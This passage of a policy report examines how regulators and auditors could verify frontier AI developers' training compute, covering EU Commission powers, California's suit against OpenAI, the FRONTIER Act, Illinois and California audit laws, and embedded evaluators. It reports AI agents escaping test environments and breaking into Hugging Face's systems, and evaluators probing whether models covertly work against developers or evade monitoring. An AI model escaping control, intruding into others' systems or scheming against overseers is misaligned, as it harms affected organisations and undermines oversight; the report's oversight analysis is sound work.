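If the Commission suspected that a provider had reported 35 per cent utilisation when the true figure was 40, it could ask which measure of utilisation the provider had used, demand the training logs for days it selected and question the engineers separately. But the logs would come from the provider, and so would the cloud bills, because Article 91 requests go only to the provider of the model. Bills lose some of their value as outside evidence when the provider supplies them.

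An undeclared run is harder for the Commission to investigate. A request under Article 91 concerns a particular model, so the Commission must already know or suspect that the model exists. Whistleblowers and the scientific panel could alert the Commission to such a model. The most promising way to find a hidden run is to sample chip-hours at random from a developer's whole fleet, but these articles do not give the Commission the power to do so.

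### The Commission's first four months

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

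The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. Such testing would make the Commission less dependent on providers' test results, but would not help it check how much compute the providers had used.

On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from test environments. In the best-known case, in July, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*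 (2026) also reports her view that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

The Commission was then still analysing the replies to its August questions, and Virkkunen described a formal investigation as a possible next step. As Mondaq and ECO describe them, the questions covered security, incidents and training data, but not compute.

### American and British government bodies

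The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, employ specialists who test advanced models. Developers give them access by agreement. Neither body has the Commission's power to demand a compute figure and fine a company for getting it wrong. They can learn a lot about what a model does, but they have no legal means of checking how a developer trained it.

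The abandoned American reporting rule would have separated the two kinds of work. It would have sent compute reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had the legal powers but whose main experience was in export controls.

In California, developers send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the attorney general enforces the law. In November 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). They would investigate possible violations of a range of AI laws.

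### California's suit against OpenAI

California has shown that a government can investigate and sue an AI developer without a regular inspection programme. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance. As IBTimes UK describes them, neither claim concerns the amount of compute OpenAI used.

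The complaint supports a narrower claim than Bonta's statement that the attack on Hugging Face was "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The state's count therefore depends on OpenAI's own records. In a passage of the complaint quoted by the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta writes that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

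The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, and an order to change its practices could cost it much more. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

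A suit of this kind comes after the damage. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the July attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If he is right, an inspector with access to the records in June might have found those signs. Similarly, California might be able to sue a developer that misled the public about a training run, but only after a leak, an accident or a confession revealed that the run had happened.

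### Choosing between public and private auditors

Governments could inspect developers themselves or supervise private firms that do so. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 conference paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, proposes three steps for choosing between the two.

1. Decide how critical the audit is. An audit is critical if the possible harm is large or poorly understood, if the company's claims are expensive to verify, or if the auditor must see sensitive information. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor appointed by one. A company may choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.
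2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them. A large number of audits that require little sensitive information favours private firms.
3. Match the audit to a type of auditor: a public body, an outsider that it appoints, a firm that the company selects or the company's own staff.

They conclude that, for advanced AI, public bodies should take part directly in tests that examine a model's internal workings or concern critical risks. Private firms under public supervision could audit a company's management and security, and run standard tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

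These steps come from nine auditing regimes, eight mainly American and one European. Three cover cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and electricity networks. The others cover aircraft, radio equipment, medical software, company accounts, financial securities and large online platforms. Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where the risks are critical and a few companies dominate the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public officials judge the evidence and collect much of it themselves. Radio devices are too numerous and varied for officials to test each one, and they do less harm when they fail, so private bodies do most of the auditing.

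The nine cases show how governments have divided the work but are weak evidence that the division is right. Stein and colleagues did not measure how well each regime performs or establish what caused the differences between them. They assume that a regime works better when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. They also use some crude measures, estimating public concern from the number of Google News results and the rarity of an auditor's skills from salaries. Nine cases are too few to separate the effect of risk from that of history or politics.

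Stein and colleagues mention audits of computing resources but do not say who should do them. Under their three steps, the choice of inspector would depend on the check. Private auditors could count chips and compare bills under public supervision, because the methods are familiar and the information is less sensitive. Officials or experts they appoint would handle training logs and re-runs, because these checks are not standardised and expose a model's size and training data. Direct public inspection is also more practical here than it would be for radio equipment, because there are few very large runs.

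### Pay, skill, speed and political misuse

Critics of government inspection doubt that public bodies can hire the right people. An engineer who can spot a false utilisation figure can usually earn far more at a developer. Public bodies could instead appoint outside experts for a few weeks at a time, and Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited specialists from universities and companies. But people who have recently managed large training runs are likely to have had a contract with a developer in the past 12 months. The Commission can appoint them anyway and accept some risk of bias, or rely on academics who may never have worked on a run that large.

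Staff numbers are a separate problem. Stein and colleagues estimate from staffing in other industries that a public body would need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. They call this a first, rough approximation. The AI Office was adding 38 people when enforcement began. Its many other duties include helping to enforce a ban, in effect since 2 December, on AI systems that generate non-consensual nudes (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

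Checking declared compute would need far fewer people. Suppose one inspector spent three weeks each on the chip inventory, the logs, the bills, the power and network data, and the staff interviews, for a total of 15 weeks per training run. Epoch AI counted about 18 models above the European threshold. Even if all 18 appeared in the same year, checking them would take 270 weeks of work, or six people working 45 weeks each. This estimate leaves out re-runs and the search for undeclared runs, which could take much longer. For declared runs, a government's main difficulty would be finding six people with the right experience and giving them access.

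Officials can also be slow. The Commission sent its first requests within a month of gaining its powers, but was still analysing the replies about ten weeks later. It put specific questions about the escaped agents to OpenAI more than three months after the attack on Hugging Face. A standing list of experts would save time, and interim measures would let the Commission act before finishing an investigation, but neither would make a provider's records quicker to understand. Delay is a bigger problem for stopping a dangerous model before release than for checking a past compute figure, provided the developer keeps its logs.

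A government might also use inspections to punish a company it dislikes, or to help domestic competitors. European inspections are especially open to this suspicion, because many of the leading developers are American and at least four-fifths of the scientific panel must come from the EU or associated European countries. OpenAI has made a similar complaint within the United States, saying that California has singled it out. In Europe, the Commission must give reasons for its requests, show the provider its evidence and defend any fine in court. These rules protect companies well against arbitrary fines, but less well against repeated questions and evaluations, which take up a company's time even if no fine follows.

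A provider can challenge a fine, but if the government is too lenient, the public has no equivalent way to challenge a decision not to investigate. If a company that builds on someone else's model complains about the model's provider and the Commission opens proceedings, the Commission must hear the company before closing the case. But an undeclared training run might prompt no such complaint, because only the developer's staff would know about it.

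## Private auditors required or licensed by law

A government that cannot hire enough inspectors can require developers to hire private auditors. Illinois did so in 2026, and a bill in Congress would do the same nationwide. California's rules for AI auditors do not require developers to hire one. None of these measures expressly requires an auditor to check how much compute a developer has used.

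### The FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The bill tracker LegiScan lists Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members as co-sponsors (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 17 September the bill was still in committee and had not had a hearing. Obernolte hoped for one in November and said Congress could combine the bill with other AI measures in time for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

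Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes to the model. The heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and spending on AI. A large frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

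The spending test would cover companies that California's revenue test misses. A young company that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned $60 million in three years would fall below the upper tier of SB 53, but it would need an auditor under the federal bill. Supporters quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argue that the test also spares smaller companies unnecessary paperwork. The Commerce Department could raise any of these thresholds but could not lower them, even if better algorithms made models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations just as dangerous as those above the threshold.

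A large developer would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether it had followed its frontier AI framework, the published document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see records and systems and talk to staff, but the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read sensitive documents at the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

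Very large developers would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security. The annual auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, while an IVO must judge whether the framework and the developer's governance and safeguards are good enough. They are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The bill gives no formula for weighing the two, so each licence applicant would propose its own methods.

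An applicant for a licence would submit those methods, a plan for keeping them up to date, its staff's qualifications and the names of any subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding that:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading, or the IVO departs from it in a way that seriously impairs its work
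- a material change compromises the IVO's independence
- models it verified fail the safety standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out
- new technology has made its methods obsolete
- it has not met its other obligations.

The main risk for an IVO would be losing its licence. The bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, unless a victim shows wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

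### What the government could do after a bad report

An IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether the response was adequate, and the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report.

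The Under Secretary could order a further assessment at any time, including one to reproduce the IVO's findings. A repeat assessment of this kind would be a back-check, a second inspection that tests the first inspector, but the bill doesn't require a different IVO to carry it out.

The bill is vague about what happens if a developer refuses to follow an IVO's recommendation. It sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or misrepresenting facts in the follow-up report, but it does not list rejecting the IVO's advice among the violations. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might cover such refusals or might apply only to IVOs.

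The government would have much stronger powers over an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found one would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order, and then for renewable periods of 90 days under a final one. The penalty for breaking an order could be $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could face ten years in prison. The Secretary could not use these powers if a model's risks were unacceptable but not imminent.

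### Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies from 1 January 2028 to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

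The rules on auditors' fees and financial interests match the FRONTIER Act's almost word for word, but the Illinois audit covers more. The auditor checks compliance with all of section 10 of the law. That section requires the developer to publish a framework on set topics and follow it, issue a transparency report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

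The Illinois auditor, however, has weaker rights of access. The law grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit but, unlike the federal bill, does not mention staff or systems. A developer could argue that it does not have to let the auditor interview engineers or query the scheduler.

Illinois does not license auditors or approve a developer's choice of one. The act sets civil penalties for developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but no penalty for an auditor who writes a careless report. The attorney general may ask for the audit report, but the act entitles the state only to a redacted copy. State officials may therefore be unable to check the auditor's reasoning on the most sensitive points.

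The first Illinois audit may never take place, because the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office told Saxena that the act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If a federal law instead left the Illinois act in place, the Illinois act would let a developer comply by following the federal law, provided the state's emergency management agency found the federal audits and incident reports at least substantially equivalent.

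### California

California passed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a state designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for the designation by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, its handling of conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the findings. Engineers from competing AI companies will sit on the working groups that advise on the criteria.

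Developers do not have to hire a California IVO, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes his law as a voluntary framework. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an earlier version that gave developers a strong incentive to participate by granting civil immunity for harm caused by any AI model with a certificate from a designated private body. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit as evidence but need not treat it as conclusive. Lawmakers also dropped a proposed commission, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, that would have written minimum and advanced safety standards.

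From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to join a public register before they sell or conduct an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to assess systems they helped to build. Anyone who worked for the developer on the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit, but they may accept one the day after it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait a year.

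AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from its independence rules if they follow their profession's independence rules. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the law, after giving the auditor a chance to fix or contest the violation. The agency's website must state that registration is not an endorsement.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that these laws were building the infrastructure for later audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". She may be right if she meant legislation, but the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, and California has so far regulated auditing services without requiring developers to use them.

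### Whether auditors would check the compute figure

| Measure | Who must hire an auditor | What the auditor judges | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Decides who is covered |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Very large frontier developers | Whether the framework, governance and safeguards are adequate | Decides who is covered |
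| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with section 10 of the law | Decides who is covered |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Risks of an AI system, by the IVO's own methods | None |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Controls needed to comply with state law | None |

The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law mention the compute threshold only in their definitions, and neither requires an auditor to verify a developer's count. An auditor in Illinois would still have a good reason to ask for the count, because the developer must publish a transparency report for every new frontier model, and the auditor cannot confirm that it did so without knowing which models took more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer with one acknowledged frontier model trained another and put its compute at 9.1 × 10^25 operations by understating utilisation. A careful auditor who noticed that the second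 model had no transparency report could ask to see the calculation.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the annual auditor has less reason to ask about compute, because the audit covers only the developer's framework. The Under Secretary might add a compute check to the minimum requirements for IVO assessments, but a developer could object that the bill defines an assessment as a review of risk management, which does not obviously include counting computing operations.

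A developer that understates its only large run can treat itself as exempt, as under SB 53, so it would hire no auditor. Lawmakers could require an outside check of the compute count at a lower threshold, such as 5 × 10^25, and keep the other duties at 10^26. A developer whose true total was 1.04 × 10^26 can now escape the duties by hiding about 4 per cent of its compute, but it would have to hide more than half to avoid the outside check. The drawback is that some companies would pay for an audit although their models never came near 10^26.

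### How much an auditor needs to see

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit provides, which can vary widely even between audits of the same developer. An audit at the lowest level, AAL-1, examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. They consider AAL-1 about the best that auditors achieve today. At AAL-2, which they want the most advanced developers to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information, examine the company as a whole and rely less on what the company tells them.

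AAL-3 and AAL-4, neither of which is practical yet, require deeper and more continuous access. At AAL-4, auditors should be able to rule out deliberate deception by the company, which would give enough confidence to support an international treaty.

For a compute report, an auditor at AAL-1 might check the developer's arithmetic and accept its stated utilisation of 35 per cent. An auditor at AAL-2 could check that figure against the training logs and question engineers, with a fair chance of finding that the true figure was 40 per cent. Ruling out forged logs or a hidden cluster would require the upper levels, which use evidence the developer could not fabricate, such as sensor readings, re-runs and random checks of chips. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs the access they need for AAL-2, but neither the bill nor the Illinois law sets an assurance level. Two auditors could therefore both report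 "substantial compliance" after very different amounts of work.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) deal with a narrower task in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*: checking whether a company follows its own framework. They divide the design of a review into six questions:

- who conducts it
- which sources of information the reviewer uses
- how the reviewer assesses compliance
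- what the company discloses afterwards
- how the findings affect the development and release of models
- when the review takes place.

For each question, the paper suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer, so a company could start small. It says reviews are likely to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but could also cause security leaks, add costs and damage a company's reputation.

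Illinois law settles some of these questions. It requires an annual review by an auditor with no financial interest in the developer, and the public sees a redacted report. But it doesn't specify how a bad finding should affect a planned release, and it leaves the choice of evidence largely to the auditor and the developer. For a compute figure, that choice matters more than any other, because an auditor working from documents the developer selected is unlikely to detect a false figure.

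### Whether auditors should compete

Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants a competitive market of independent verifiers. It argues that AI systems are advancing faster than people's ability to keep them in check. Private firms could help because they can offer salaries closer to those developers pay, and can revise their methods more easily than an agency can rewrite a regulation. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, and would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid.

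There may be too few qualified firms for competition, and the bill's sponsors seem to expect a shortage. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one with capacity to take on work. IVOs could subcontract specialised tasks, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs existed and what kept others out of the market. These provisions would help if the market started slowly, but if no applicant qualified, the duty to hire an IVO would never take effect.

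The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and warned that a register without such standards would encourage poor audits, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements. The comparison supports having auditors, but accountants have detailed standards to work from. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

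Competition could also reward leniency, because a developer unhappy with a strict auditor can hire another the next year. Researchers have measured this effect in other industries where the client pays the auditor. The bar on financial interests does little to prevent it, since the audit fee gives the auditor a reason to please the client. The pressure would be unusually strong in the market for IVOs because there would be so few customers. If five developers qualified and three IVOs shared the work equally, they would average 1.7 clients each, and losing one would cost an IVO 60 per cent of its fees. The Under Secretary would also have to determine that these firms were independent of an industry that might supply nearly all their income.

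A lenient IVO would risk its licence if the models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, but this would deter leniency only to the extent that the government could discover the failure. In the same example, an IVO certain to lose a client by being strict would earn more in the short run by being lenient, unless it thought the chance of losing its licence was above 60 per cent. Frequent back-checks by a different IVO would raise that chance. An IVO would also lose less by being strict if the developer had no more lenient firm to turn to, which is a reason to hold every IVO to demanding minimum standards.

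The public may also mistake a good audit for proof that a model is safe. A developer can pass the FRONTIER Act's annual audit by perfectly following a weak framework. An IVO would assess whether the framework was adequate, but only at very large developers, and its judgement would depend on a comparison of benefits and risks about which experts could reasonably disagree. California at least dropped immunity for certified models, so an audit cannot by itself protect a developer from liability.

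If public bodies should take part directly in the most critical tests, as Stein and colleagues believe, then private verification is inadequate however well the government supervises it. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can reply that officials would keep the decisive powers. The Under Secretary could read an IVO's full report and order another assessment, but only the Secretary could suspend a model, and only federal or state attorneys general could sue for penalties. This division also avoids some of the constitutional problems of letting private bodies punish companies. But officials who rely entirely on IVOs for evidence would struggle to recognise a bad assessment, so the Commerce Department would still need some engineers able to do assessments themselves.

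## Evaluators working inside AI companies by agreement

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028. In the meantime, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. No law sets the terms, so each company negotiates what its evaluators may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish.

### Promises made in September

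Anthropic and OpenAI came under pressure after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In a September 2026 essay calling for slower development of advanced models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. CNBC (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. On 12 September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems.

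On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is one page long and voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC noted that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators or how much access they would get. A company could therefore keep its pledge while giving its evaluator far less access than an employee has.

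Anthropic had already chosen the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty's staff will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Faculty's staff will be able to observe training, talk to Anthropic's employees and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

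OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four evaluators. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs.

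### The terms

| Evaluator and host | Who pays | What it sees of training runs | Who sets the scope | What it may publish | How the work can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Training, with access like an employee's | Anthropic announced the task | No agreed standard for reporting | Depends on Anthropic's funding |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI provides computing and has a policy of offering payment | Selected checkpoints, relevant data, records of changes to training | Apollo, within OpenAI's access rules | Two reports, after OpenAI requests redactions | After four months |
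| METR at OpenAI | METR takes no payment from AI companies | Checkpoints, model outputs and monitoring records from one run | OpenAI chose the run, METR sets priorities within it | Subject to OpenAI's publication protocol | First phase covers one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing | Selected tests and many transcripts from past runs | OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Its own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | After six weeks, with a larger follow-up intended |
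| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI has a policy of offering payment | Model internals during training | Work serves OpenAI's researchers first | Findings as the work progresses | Continues only if OpenAI agrees |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the company's policy on payment and includes extracts from its earlier contracts. Under those contracts, assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and the terms of the agreement were also confidential. Under the new, more open agreements, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also tell readers how the redactions affected its conclusions.

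Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce's staff found an undeclared run, this rule would probably cover the resulting model, and the public would not learn of it from Transluce.

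No law in force requires either company to host evaluators, so both can let an arrangement lapse. Whether they could end one early depends on the contracts. The terms Transluce has published do not cover early termination.

### Whether any evaluator could confirm a compute total

Accenture, through Faculty, has the best chance of confirming how much compute a declared training run used. Employees who work on training can read the run's logs, so an evaluator with similar access could check the reported figures against those logs. But Anthropic has asked Faculty to examine safeguards and model behaviour. To check a compute total, Faculty would need a broader assignment and engineers who had worked on large runs. METR may also be able to check compute totals at Anthropic. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes METR as having employee-level access to Anthropic's systems.

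None of the four OpenAI agreements appears to give an evaluator enough information to check the company's reports on compute and training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes an announcement in which OpenAI offers assessors some of the resources its researchers have, including checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documentation. The announcement does not mention scheduler logs, chip inventories or cloud bills.

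METR comes closest to checking training compute, because it will study a single large run in detail. During reinforcement learning, a model generates text and then learns from some of it. By the usual estimate, generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes another six. To calculate the run's compute, METR would therefore need the model's size and the total numbers of tokens generated and learned from, which a sample of the outputs would not provide. It would also have to add the compute used in earlier training, which its assessment does not cover.

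An undeclared run would be even harder to rule out, because none of the five evaluators has announced that it will count chips or account for a company's whole fleet of them. Accenture's staff might hear about such a run from colleagues, but this is less likely at OpenAI because of the rules on talking to employees.

### The dispute over access at OpenAI

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. She said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. None of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's employees use.

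Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, proposed arranging visits for staff interviews so that an employer could not tell who had reported a problem. Apollo also may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

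Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI has also narrowed METR's work. In October METR published a proposal for assessing unreleased models, under which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as employees. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its announcement that the assessment will be "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

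The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. He thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House Accord but fall short of what Altman promised in September. The published terms support his view on the promise, but OpenAI may still keep it, since Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

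More access will help only if evaluators have time to use it. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a third researcher had six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Outsiders who test models before release also have to work quickly. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that these testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five working days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says at least 20 are often necessary. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are a clear improvement, though Transluce's subject is narrower than that of a full compute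 audit.

### Evaluators' other business with the companies

Accenture also helps Anthropic sell AI to businesses, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. A critical report from Faculty could therefore damage a relationship worth more to Accenture than the evaluation. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. When NPR asked about the conflict, Accenture referred to the companies' press releases, which did not address it, and Anthropic did not respond.

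Anthropic has defended paying Accenture directly, saying that the work was too important and urgent to wait for a settled system of funding, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It is also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money. These points answer the objection to the fee, at least for now, but not the objection to the joint business group. Anthropic could have avoided that conflict by choosing a firm that did not help to sell its products, though it might have struggled to find one as large.

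Evaluators that take no fee can still depend on a company. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. When it assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI is different. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He sees the refusal as a sign of its motives, but thinks its work for OpenAI looks much like a contractor's.

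### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Korbak and Balesni told CNBC they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was completing contracts with assessors.

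Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies, which the company was still working out at the time. Balesni had been discussing with outsiders how AI companies could keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he told his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

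Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. She says IT did not remove her access when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information for an article about models that would be harder to monitor.

The explanations for Korbak's and Balesni's dismissals could both be partly true, because an employee can break a rule on sensitive information by talking to an evaluator. Deciding between the explanations would require the messages Korbak and Balesni sent and the policies in force at the time. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to third parties. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly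 how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would also help OpenAI, because it could then show which rule an employee had broken.

### Auditing how a company divides its compute

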